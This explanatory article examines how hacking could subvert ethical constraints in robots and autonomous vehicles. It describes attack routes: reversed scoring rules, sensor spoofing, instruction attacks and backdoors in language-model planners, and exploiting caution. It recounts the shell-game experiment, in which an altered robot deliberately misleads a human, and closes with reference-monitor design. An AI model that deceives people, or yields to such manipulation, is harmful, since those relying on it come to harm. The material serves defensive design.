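# Hacking of autonomous vehicles and robots as a threat to their ethical behaviour

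## How machines are made to behave ethically, and what it means to hack them

An autonomous machine is a vehicle or robot that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each one. Driverless taxis, hospital delivery robots and some military drones are examples. Since such machines can hurt people, many designers give them ethical constraints, which are rules, weights or checks meant to keep the machine's actions morally acceptable. These constraints are engineered, usually in software, and a determined person can rewrite them, feed them false information or exploit them without changing them. Hacking, in the broad sense used here, includes all three.

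There are now many such machines. The American robotaxi company Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026, judging by two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Figures for humanoid robots usually count shipments, not machines in use. The market-research firm IDC estimated nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026), though other counts range from 19,100 to more than 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

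Waymo recalled its cars because they had driven into closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. No attacker was involved, but each recall covered every car, across two generations of the driving system. That would matter to an attacker, because a single flaw in shared software can be present in thousands of vehicles at once.

### One decision, from sensors to motors

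A robot delivering a package in an office building collects raw readings from its cameras and range sensors. Software turns these readings into a world model, an internal picture of the objects, people and places around the robot. A planner uses the world model to work out what to do, and the motors do it. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes three levels between intention and movement. The controller starts with a goal, such as "Deliver the package to room 221", then breaks it into tasks (follow the corridor, open the door) and each task into motor actions (raise the arm, turn the wrist joint).

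Suppose someone is standing behind the door. The robot's goal doesn't mention people, so its designers must add a constraint to keep it from hitting this person. They can limit the motors so that the arm never pushes hard enough to injure. They can make the planner weigh risk to people, as one kind of driving planner does when it distributes risk among road users. They can write safety rules into the text that a language-model planner reads. Or they can put a separate check between the planner and the motors to stop a dangerous action before the arm moves.

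The limit on the motors works whether or not the robot has detected anybody. The other constraints all depend on the world model, so they won't block an action that would harm the person behind the door if the sensors missed that person.

### Four forms of constraint

The simplest form of ethical behaviour in a machine is safe behaviour that its designers build in. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield gives the example of a robot constrained to stop when it detects a person stepping in front of it. The designers did the ethical reasoning beforehand, so the robot does none itself.

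Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted armed robots to be able to weigh particular situations, so it built an ethical governor, a separate component that blocks proposed actions that break set ethical rules. Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that researchers generally credit the group with the first working system for ethical reasoning in a machine. When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor intercepts the command and turns the sensor data into logical statements about the target and its surroundings. It checks these against prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations, drawn from the rules of engagement alone. The robot may fire only if firing breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it. Even then, a further step searches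 for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to bystanders, and the governor blocks the attack if no option is acceptable. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it had authority to attack, but the governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

Dennis and Fisher point out that this design makes a large assumption: that the robot can identify its targets accurately. The test scenarios supplied correct information from the start, so they are good evidence that the governor reaches the right verdict when its information is true. They do not show how it would respond to the false information an attacker would supply.

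Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used simulation where Arkin had used logic. In an example from Winfield, described in the electronics magazine Elektor, a robot detects that a person (played in the laboratory by a second robot) is heading for a hole. The robot simulates its possible next moves and finds that going ahead and to the left would take it to its destination, while going ahead and to the right would block the person's path. An ethical rule puts saving the person above every other result, including the robot's own safety, so the robot goes right.

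*Towards an ethical robot*, by Winfield, Blum and Liu, presented the first machine of this type in 2014. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2017 design, the ethical layer, runs a similar loop on a small humanoid. The controller generates a few possible actions, and the layer predicts the outcome of each from its models of the robot, the human and the world, then gives each outcome a single score. According to Dennis and Fisher, the score is a weighted sum of factors including how close any human comes to danger, how close the robot comes to danger, and how close it gets to its goal. Those weights define the robot's ethics. In four experiments, the layer protected a second robot, which stood in for the human, from harm in simple situations. The conditions were favourable, because four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on both robots' helmets thirty times a second, and a delivery robot in a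 corridor has no such help.

Language models have made it possible to give robots rules written in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), recall how roboticists answered in 2009 when someone asked about building in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" This Google DeepMind team uses the term "robot constitution" for a list of safety rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of the model's prompt. A robot chef whose constitution requires it to deal with fire hazards should refuse an instruction to walk away from a lit stove. With the best constitution the team generated, the model's judgements agreed with those of human raters 84.3% of the time on the team's benchmark, so even without an attack it disagreed with them in about one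 case in six.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Most of this literature uses the philosopher James Moor's vocabulary. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* defines an implicit ethical agent as one with ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals or an aircraft that warns its pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a situation and determine what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's lowest category covers machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and his highest covers full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as normal adult humans do.

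The robot that stops for pedestrians is an implicit ethical agent. Dennis and Fisher class both Arkin's governor and the Bristol robots as explicit, and a planner that applies a written constitution to a new kitchen seems to be explicit too. Winfield also calls the Bristol robot explicit, but admits that it is an "ethical zombie" that has to follow harm-minimising rules fixed by its programmers and cannot justify its decisions afterwards. Calling it explicit is arguably a generous reading of Moor, who wants an explicit agent to work out a reasonable resolution when principles clash, because the Bristol robot resolves clashes using a ranking that somebody else chose in advance.

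The location of a machine's ethical rules matters for security. Explicit rules are stored as text, logic or numbers, more or less apart from the rest of the program. Vanderelst and Winfield see an advantage in keeping the rules in a separate layer, which engineers can inspect and verify on its own. However, an intruder can find that layer just as easily. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues' *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield warns that an ethical robot's rules form a single point of vulnerability.

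Attackers can also defeat implicit constraints. Moor's example of an implicit *unethical* agent is a computer that a virus has set to send spam. But some implicit constraints offer very little to attack. Winfield illustrates the implicit category with a blunt plastic airline knife, which has no rules to rewrite.

### The routes open to an attacker

A recent descendant of the governor makes the targets easy to pick out. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), place a filter between the planner and the motors. The planner proposes an action u₀, and the filter passes on whichever action u gives the smallest value of

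‖u − u₀‖² + η · Ψ(x̂, u)

The first term measures how far the filter departs from the proposal. Ψ adds up the violations of every norm, weighted by each norm's importance, x̂ is the machine's estimate of the state of the world, and η sets how heavily violations count. The filter was designed for dependability in general, but the formula also suggests ways to attack it. If an attacker sets η to zero, the filter passes every proposal unchanged. If x̂ is false, the filter may compute a violation of zero for an action that will hit someone. An attacker who controls the planner chooses u₀ and can send the filter proposals that its designers never thought to test.

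The most complete attack is a takeover, in which the attacker gains control of the machine's computers or of the cloud account that commands it. The attacker could then delete the ethical rules, but a smaller change could be enough. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) notes that a small change in the Bristol design's code, even a typing error, could completely reverse the robot's priorities. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately changed one line of code in a laboratory shell game and made a helpful robot competitive or aggressive. Their result shows how little an intruder would have to alter, but not how hard it would be to get in, since they were editing their own robot.

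A sensor attack changes what the machine perceives without breaking into its computers or altering its code or rules. According to Elektor, Winfield said that the example of the hole depends on the robot sensing the world sufficiently well and copying what it senses accurately into its internal model. An attacker who interferes with either step could make the robot guard people from a nonexistent hole or fail to respond to a real one.

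When a language model plans a machine's actions, an attacker can use crafted words, whether spoken, typed or displayed in the scene, to make it act harmfully. This is called an instruction attack. It can work because the model receives both its safety rules and the attacker's words as language, and may give priority to the attacker's words. Sermanet and colleagues note that other researchers have already demonstrated such attacks on commercial robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a technical report on Google DeepMind's robot models, describes a cruder test in which the model was prompted to swap its understanding of desirable and undesirable. Its safety judgements got worse, and further training together with constitutional methods reduced this effect.

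A machine can also be corrupted before anyone switches it on, through its training or its suppliers. An attacker who can influence the training data, or a firm that provides the model, may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Corruption can also happen openly. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) gives the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation and that internet users very quickly trained to make morally questionable statements. A robot maker that starts from another company's language model inherits its flaws. The wording of a constitution makes some difference. Sermanet and colleagues found that long, prescriptive constitutions hold up better with a compromised base model than short ones, which rely more on the model already behaving well.

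A fifth route is to trigger the machine's own caution, which requires no intrusion or deception. If a robot always stops for people, anyone can keep it stopped by standing in its way. Winfield's warning in Poulsen and colleagues covers this too, since it is about people who "game" ethical robots as well as people who hack them. In Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), which Sermanet and colleagues retell, a robot circles a pool endlessly, caught between an order and a danger to itself, until a human deliberately approaches the danger and the law about protecting humans overrides everything else. The human means well, but a thief could use the same trick to draw a guard robot away from its post.

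Security engineers usually classify the damage from an attack by which of three properties is lost. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information. Integrity means nobody can alter information or software without authority. Availability means the system works when people need it. For the delivery robot, leaked video from inside the building is a loss of confidentiality, a rewritten safety rule is a loss of integrity, and a robot stuck in the corridor is a loss of availability.

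The attack routes do not match these properties one to one. A takeover can destroy all of them. A sensor attack corrupts the world model but leaves every file on the machine intact, so it breaches integrity only if the term is extended from stored data to the accuracy of what the machine perceives. An attacker who provokes the machine into caution reduces only its availability, and every rule still works as its author intended. A loss of confidentiality can also lead to a loss of availability, because an attacker who has read the robot's rules knows what will make it stop.

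## Deciding whether to give a machine explicit ethical rules

The main security argument for leaving explicit ethical rules out of a machine is that an attacker can't rewrite rules the machine doesn't have. Vanderelst and Winfield, who had built such rules into robots, base this argument on their shell-game experiment. Whether it works depends on exactly what their one-line change did in that experiment.

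### The shell game

In the street version of the game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on which one. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a robot assistant with X-ray vision that would point out the right cup. In the laboratory, they replaced the cups with two "response buttons", spots marked on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. A robot pressed a button by walking onto it. They used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with a red one standing in for the human and a blue one acting as the assistant. The assistant ran a version of the ethical layer and received the correct answer at the start of each trial. The human set off towards one of the buttons without knowing the answer.

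About once a second, the ethical layer evaluated five actions for the assistant: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred the human's destination from the direction of movement, then extended both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths would bring the robots within half a metre of each other, it predicted that they would stop there, since both ran obstacle-avoidance software. It also assumed that the human would go wherever the assistant pointed.

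The layer then scored each predicted outcome with this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is a robot's final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The score is close to 0 on the wrong button, exactly 0.5 a quarter of a metre away from it, and above 0.99 from three-quarters of a metre outwards. The layer calculated one score for the human, q_human, and one for the assistant, q_robot. A single line of code determined which of them counted:

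- Helpful robot: q = q_human
- Selfish robot (Vanderelst and Winfield call it "competitive"): q = q_robot
- Aggressive robot: q = −q_human

The layer enforced the action with the highest q, provided that the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart. The human's score for each action is then roughly as follows.

| Assistant's action | q_human if the human is heading for the wrong button | q_human if the human is heading for the correct button |
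|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.92 | 1.0 |

The 0.92 figure is for a case in which the assistant reaches the wrong button first and the human stops half a metre short of it.

When the human is heading for the wrong button, the helpful robot points to the correct one, which raises the human's score from 0.08 to 1.0. The minus sign reverses the ranking, so pointing to the correct button becomes the worst of the five options at −1.0, while doing nothing ties for best at −0.08. Vanderelst and Winfield don't explain how the layer breaks ties, but in the experiment the aggressive robot stood still and let the human lose.

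When the human is heading for the correct button, standing still scores −1.0 for the aggressive robot because it would let the human win. Pointing to the wrong button scores −0.08, so the robot does that, and the human changes course and loses. The selfish robot ignores the human's interests. It walks to the correct button and gets in the human's way if the human is going there too.

Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each combination of setting and first choice, and the robots behaved as expected from the arithmetic. They call the result "hardly surprising". The red robot followed the pointing arm because they had programmed it to, so the experiment can't show how often a person would take a robot's bad advice.

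An onlooker who didn't know the answer couldn't tell the aggressive robot from the helpful one until the human lost, because both robots either stood still or pointed. Obstacle avoidance kept running under all three settings, but it didn't protect the human from the aggressive robot, which caused harm by pointing and didn't need to touch anyone.

### Makers, settings and hackers

In the 2018 version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways in which someone could make an ethical robot behave unethically. In one, a dishonest manufacturer could build in unethical behaviour, much subtler than that in the shell game, to exploit vulnerable customers or gain a market advantage. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. They see no technical defence against such a manufacturer, so they rely on its fear of damaging its reputation and on standards such as BS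 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots.

Vanderelst and Winfield think adjustable settings are perhaps a more serious problem. If the rules are in a file that owners can edit, an owner or a support engineer could push the robot's behaviour outside acceptable limits, deliberately or by mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield would remove the settings and hard-code the rules. But Adam Poulsen, in a paper with colleagues, wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values, which is harder if nobody can adjust the rules.

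They worry most about malicious hacking, because fixing the rules in the code doesn't stop an intruder who can change the code. They imagine someone altering the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turning them into lethal weapons. They argue that cars without explicit ethics, though also open to hacking, would be far harder to weaponise. An explicitly ethical robot is, in their view, "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack" because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules. They consider encrypting the rules, or making the robot authenticate them with a server, but doubt that either would stop an attacker who was prepared to steal the keys.

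Writing in Poulsen and colleagues in 2019, Winfield warned that the few lines of code expressing a robot's ethical rules are a single point of vulnerability. He called ethical robots unusually vulnerable because of how dangerous the effects of compromised rules would be. This emphasis differs slightly from that of the 2018 paper, which also claims that the attack would be easier. The shell game supports neither claim very directly, because it shows only how small the change can be.

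### A change of mind

Vanderelst and Winfield drew different conclusions from the same experiment in 2016 and 2018. In the 2016 preprint, they were still "advocating for ethical robots". They worried mainly about unscrupulous manufacturers and designers, mentioned hackers once, and saw legislation as the solution. That August, Winfield wrote on Robohub that the benefits of ethical robots "far outweigh the risks", and that with driverless cars there might be no choice but to build them. His solution was to make it impossible to hack a robot's ethics.

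By February 2018 Winfield had changed position. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) says, "Now I'm not so sure." The published paper concludes that, even with strong ethical governance, the risk of someone compromising the rules raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real-world robots on which people's safety depends. The data had not changed, so the shift seems to come from taking hackers more seriously and losing confidence that engineering or regulation would keep them out. The change is reasonable, but the 2018 paper adds no new evidence about how likely an attack is.

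Winfield continued the research. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote that engineers would have to guarantee a machine's ethical decision-making and safeguard it against misuse before it could leave the laboratory. At the time, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics. In 2019, Winfield wrote that commercial development of explicitly ethical machines had not started. Robot constitutions have since made explicit rules much easier to add.

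### Are the rules the dangerous part?

The case against ethical robots has two parts. First, a robot that protects people has to predict what they will do and what would hurt them, and an attacker can use the same predictions to cause harm. Second, an attacker can reverse the robot's priorities by finding and changing only a few rules.

The capability argument fits the shell game well. The aggressive robot could mislead the human only because it could work out where the human was going and what pointing would achieve. But machines other than ethical robots also have this ability. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk so that it doesn't hit them. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing contains a good deal of information about people's weaknesses, whether or not it has a constitution.

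If the designers of the shell-game robot had kept its predictions but deleted its ethical score, an intruder would have to write a scoring rule instead of reversing one, which means adding a line or two of code. Leaving out the ethical rules therefore adds little security if the machine needs to model people anyway. It adds more for a simple machine, such as a floor cleaner that turns round whenever it bumps into something, because an ethical layer would introduce a model of people that an attacker could use.

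Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks that capable machines will acquire the dangerous knowledge regardless, because a machine that can learn facts in any domain will learn what harms people. Rosas considers it unwise to build such a machine without the further knowledge that harms are bad, since it would then avoid harm to itself with no regard for harm to others. Rosas was writing about how future machines would behave on their own, not about hacking. But the argument weakens the case for leaving ethics out of a capable machine to make it safe from hackers, because the machine would still have the knowledge an attacker would exploit.

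*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) is more optimistic, predicting that a machine with a full store of ethical knowledge will not reprogram itself to get around its ethics, because doing so would be unethical. This might hold for changes the machine makes to itself, but it offers no protection against an intruder, who can edit a file without the machine's agreement.

The concern that explicit ethical rules let an attacker misuse many cars at once is harder to dismiss. An attacker who takes over the steering of an ordinary car has to drive it, and can drive only so many cars at once. But if the attacker reverses the rule by which cars evaluate outcomes, the software in every car that receives the change will apply the reversed rule without further control. This may be why Vanderelst and Winfield think cars without explicit ethics are so much harder to weaponise.

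But many ordinary driving planners also assign a penalty to collisions, and that penalty is a number in a program, much like q. An intruder who could reverse one could presumably reverse the other. The word "uniquely" implies a comparison, but Vanderelst and Winfield never tried to corrupt a similar robot without ethical rules, so their experiment doesn't measure how much extra work that would take.

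Having few rules, in a layer that engineers can inspect and even prove properties of, also makes the machine easier to defend against hackers. A single point of vulnerability is easier to protect than vulnerabilities spread across a million lines of code.

The damage also depends on what the ethical component can do, a factor often missing from the argument about hacking. The Bristol ethical layer can both prevent and enforce actions. If someone reverses its score, it selects the most harmful candidate action and makes the robot carry it out.

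A component that can only block actions is less useful to an attacker than one that can choose them. If someone reverses its decisions, it will allow dangerous actions and block safe ones, but the planner must still propose something dangerous before anyone gets hurt. Arkin's governor mostly blocks actions, but its final step searches for the least harmful way to attack, and reversing that search could be worse than switching it off. A designer worried about hacking therefore has a reason to let the ethical component veto actions but very rarely choose them.

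### What an attacker could do without the rules

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, discuss the same danger under the name "corruptibility". Malicious designers, hackers or coding errors could corrupt a machine's moral reasoning, and Cave and colleagues accept that such reasoning may be especially vulnerable, as Vanderelst and Winfield argue. They write that if the technique that makes a machine ethical can easily make it unethical, this weighs severely against using it. But they don't think avoiding ethical reasoning would solve the problem, because many machines without it are also open to error and corruption. They add that ethical reasoning might even make existing systems more resilient.

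Cave and colleagues don't develop that possibility, but an ethical governor is one example of how it might work. If an instruction attack makes a robot's planner propose a dangerous action, a separate governor can still block it. Explicit rules can therefore hinder an attacker who can only mislead the planner from outside, even though they help one who has broken into the machine and can edit them.

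The decision therefore depends partly on who is likely to attack the machine. A delivery robot in a public corridor meets strangers all day, and any of them can talk to it or hold up a sign, but far fewer people could alter its software. If its designers can restrict software access to a handful of trusted engineers, the rules probably do more good than harm. If the robot accepts software changes from almost anyone on the building's network, Vanderelst and Winfield's warning fully applies.

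Designers could also let the machine learn its ethics from examples, so that its behaviour would not depend on a few lines of code that an attacker could corrupt by reversing a single sign. However, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* warns that carefully crafted case descriptions could lead a learning machine to bad conclusions, and that people could slowly train it away from moral behaviour without necessarily needing any technical knowledge.

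Cave and colleagues also warn that a corrupted machine would be more dangerous if it could produce persuasive explanations, because it could convince people to accept behaviour that they would otherwise question. This worry has become more pressing since language models began to plan robots' actions. The shell-game assistant could only point, but one that could give a plausible reason for choosing the wrong cup might fool the player for longer. Yet Winfield wants robots in general to be able to explain themselves. In Poulsen and colleagues, he argues that an elderly person should be able to ask a care robot why it has just done something and get a plain answer. This feature would help people understand an uncorrupted robot but could help a corrupted one deceive them, so it needs as much protection as the rules it explains.

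### Safe machines and moral machines

Researchers were also having a broader debate at the time about whether to build moral machines, and hacking played a surprisingly small part in it. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine six reasons that researchers give for building machines with moral reasoning and reject them all. They want engineers to build "safe robots" and policymakers to place a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They mention hackers only in passing, when discussing the personal data that home robots might expose, and their argument doesn't depend on the threat of hacking.

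Their remedies would still help against hackers. They point out that manufacturers have always dealt with dangerous technology by adding safety features or limiting where people use it. A lawnmower has a guard over its blades, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. A metal guard keeps working whatever happens to the software, and keeping a machine away from people limits whom it can hurt if hackers take it over.

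One of the reasons they reject bears directly on security. Some researchers hope that a moral machine would refuse to let people misuse it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired burglar talks a robot into helping with new burglaries. They object that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. In their example, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape domestic violence in her car, but the car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting.

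Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that this example counts against the simple machine. A car with a fixed alcohol limit can't take the violence into account, whereas a moral machine could at least try to. They are right about the woman in the example. But a car that makes exceptions for emergencies gives other drunk drivers a reason to fake one, which a fixed limit does not. In general, a machine that takes more circumstances into account gives attackers more to fake.

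Formosa and Ryan's main reply is that safety and morality are a false choice. They describe three kinds of case in which a merely safe machine falls short:

- Doing nothing would allow harm, as when someone falls into a river and a robot could attempt a rescue.
- The machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would when medicine is scarce.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

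Even in these cases, they would use a moral machine only when handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

These cases are a good argument against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but they don't answer Vanderelst and Winfield. None of the nine objections that Formosa and Ryan try to rebut is about hacking, and each of their cases gives the machine a power that an attacker could take over. A rescue robot must be able to grab people, a triage robot must be able to put one patient ahead of another, and a care robot must have some control over medication. To answer the security argument, Formosa and Ryan would need to show that the good these powers do outweighs the damage they could cause if corrupted.

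That balance probably differs between machines. Formosa and Ryan emphasise the driverless car that must hit either one person or several, but they accept that safer cars will face this choice less often because they may be able to stop in time. A rule about whom to hit would then matter in a few emergencies, while an attacker who had changed it might be able to exploit it on any journey, so its benefit seems too small to justify the risk. This argument doesn't apply to weights that spread everyday risk among road users, since they affect every trip. A care robot has much more use for explicit rules because every day it may meet patients who refuse their medicine. Winfield took nearly the opposite view in 2016, using driverless cars as the example of a machine that might leave designers no choice but to include explicit rules.

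### Rules, limits or both

Almost nobody in this debate objects to built-in limits. Formosa and Ryan note that no one disputes the need for safe and reliable machines, and Winfield and colleagues want designers to make robots at least implicit ethical agents. The debate is about when to add explicit rules.

According to Cave and colleagues, ethical reasoning becomes important when ethicists can't formulate a complete rule and the possible situations are too varied to list. An automated factory may be extremely complicated, but if the only moral requirement is that the machines stop when a person walks onto the production floor, the designers can write that rule in advance. Detecting the person may be difficult, but once the system has done so there is nothing left to decide. A cash machine doesn't need ethical reasoning either, but a robot that has to balance a patient's health against the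 patient's wishes may well need it.

For machines that don't need ethical reasoning, built-in limits alone are the better choice. They contain no ranking of outcomes for an attacker to reverse, and some of them are mechanical. But an intruder can still delete a speed limit that exists only in software. People can also exploit a machine's caution. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* describes a possible case in which children learn that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of it, and the delays annoy passengers until somebody disables the safeguard.

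Relying on explicit rules alone allows flexibility, but the machine's ethical behaviour then depends entirely on those rules staying intact. This is difficult to justify for any machine heavy or fast enough to injure someone, because a single change to the rules could remove all protection or make the rules themselves produce harmful behaviour.

Poulsen argues for combining explicit ethics with built-in limits that always take priority. An autonomous wheelchair, for example, could have proximity sensors that force it to stop when something is close ahead. Within that limit, it could decide on ethical grounds to let an impatient user steer for more independence. If the user were about to hit someone, the wheelchair would lock the controls and return to autonomous mode. Poulsen would not give explicit ethics to some machines, such as a surgical robot, whose ethical decisions could disrupt the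 operation and injure the patient.

Poulsen proposed this order of priority for safety in general, but it also suits a machine that might be attacked. An intruder who reversed the wheelchair's ethical rules could make it unhelpful or controlling, but the sensors would still stop it before it hit anyone. This works only if the stop is independent of the rules. If both run on the same computer, an attacker who takes it over can disable both, and an attack on a sensor they share can feed both false data.

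For a machine that needs moral judgement, the most defensible choice is to have both explicit ethical rules and safety limits, preferably with rules that mostly block actions and seldom initiate them. The limits will not prevent every harm. In the shell game, obstacle avoidance worked perfectly while the aggressive robot sent the human to the wrong button. Likewise, a proximity sensor would not stop a corrupted care robot from pointing its patient to the wrong pills.

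## Specifying what must be protected, and how that differs from ordinary cybersecurity

A care robot that points its patient to the wrong pills might have a reversed rule, a false picture of the pill box or a planner that somebody has tricked. Each fault needs a different defence, so the robot's engineers have to decide what they are protecting. The requirement that "nobody can make it behave unethically" is too vague to test. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because it means showing that the designers foresaw every threat. Engineers can get further with a list of narrower properties, each with its own test, though the list may leave something out.

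Suppose the robot works in a residential home. It recognises residents, reads the labels on their pill boxes and builds a world model from what it sees. Its planner proposes several actions, such as handing over a box, pointing to one or calling a nurse. A separate check predicts each action's outcome for the resident and scores it, with heavy penalties for giving the wrong pills, giving a double dose or overriding a refusal. The robot carries out only the highest-scoring action, much as in the Bristol ethical layer.

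### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that every action must pass comes from military computing. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on behalf of an expert panel that commercial systems couldn't do this safely. The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at forbidden files. Manufacturers had dismissed the possibility of deliberate attacks, so they designed their controls to contain accidents and errors.

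Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the requesting program may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how an existing computer, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and the hardware suspended the confinement while the operating system did this, so the check didn't always run. The operating system couldn't count as the check either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big for anyone to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

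Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they distrusted systems that save time by remembering earlier approvals. If a doctor cancels a prescription at noon, the care robot mustn't rely on an approval it stored at nine to give the drug.

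An ethical check in a robot sits where a reference monitor sits in a computer, between the program that requests an action and the hardware that carries it out. Anderson's requirements for reference monitors therefore apply to it almost unchanged. But a reference monitor can look up its answer in a table of permissions, whereas the ethical check has to work out what would happen to the people nearby, so it also needs an accurate model of the world.

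A care robot also needs a plan for its own failure. A computer can keep its data secret by refusing every request, but a robot that refuses every action may leave someone lying on the floor. Engineers can draw on runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor supervises an unverified controller and a safe backup takes over when necessary. A care robot needs this as well as a reference monitor. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) assigns complete mediation and protected policy enforcement to reference monitors, and supervision and fallback to runtime assurance.

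Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the principles had become staples of security practice, but that complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive". Robot makers therefore shouldn't assume that the computer industry will provide a finished solution.

### Seven properties

For the care robot, these requirements lead to seven properties. The table gives each one a definition, a violation and a test.

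| Property | Definition | Example of a violation | What would count as meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the rules and weights | Only authorised people can change the rules, their weights or the code that applies them | An intruder puts a minus sign in front of the resident's score | The robot proves, at start-up and while running, that its rules and code match the approved version |
| Integrity of the world model | The facts the check relies on are accurate and recent enough for a correct verdict | Somebody swaps the labels on two pill boxes | Errors stay below a stated limit in tests against a stated set of sensor attacks |
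| Complete mediation | No action reaches the motors or the loudspeaker without passing the check | A maintenance program moves the arm directly | Engineers have listed every route to the motors and loudspeaker, and shown that each one passes the check or is closed |
| Isolation of the check from the planner | Control of the planner gives nobody the power to alter, disable or mislead the check | The same crafted sentence fools both | Testers who fully control the planner can't get a harmful action through |
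| Authorised and reversible changes | The right people approve every change and can undo it, but nobody can bring back a version with known flaws | An intruder reinstalls last year's genuine rules, which have a known flaw | The robot rejects unapproved and withdrawn versions, and staff have practised undoing a bad update |
| Availability, with a defined behaviour on failure | The check answers in time, and if it can't, the robot does what its designers chose in advance | An intruder overloads the check, and nobody has decided what the robot should do without it | The robot meets a stated deadline and carries out the chosen behaviour when testers disable the check |
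| A trustworthy record | Investigators can establish what the robot perceived, proposed, blocked and did, and under which rules | An intruder restores the original rules after an hour and deletes the log | An outsider can reconstruct a staged attack from the record and detect any deletion |

Attestation, a proof that a machine is running the approved software and rules, has to cover more than the file that contains the rules. In the shell game, Vanderelst and Winfield changed how the program combined its scores but not the scoring formula, so testing the formula alone would have found nothing wrong.

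Authorised staff can also remove a rule without noticing. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, studied "skills", packages of written instructions that a language model reads before a given kind of task. A skill for a living-room camera might explain how to start the video and also require consent from every resident it would affect. When a better model arrives, maintainers often delete instructions that it no longer seems to need. If they test only requests that everyone has consented to, the results will be the same with or without the consent rule.

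Zhan and colleagues automated this pruning for twelve skills and four models. It removed between 94.5% and 97.9% of the clauses, and the models still did their permitted tasks. The researchers then repeated the requests with one necessary condition missing, such as a resident's consent, in 108 trials per model. Although every deletion had passed its test and nobody had attacked the models, each model with the pruned skills carried out between 43 and 108 actions that it should not have.

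The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for complete mediation. When the researchers restored the missing conditions to the model's input text, two models committed no violations, one committed a single violation and one committed 28. When they moved the conditions into a check between the model and the device, all four committed none. However, the check reduced one model's success on permitted tasks by more than the ten percentage points the researchers had allowed. These trials took place in a simulated world where every protected action had to go through the check, and Zhan and colleagues point out that the result does not cover routes that bypass it.

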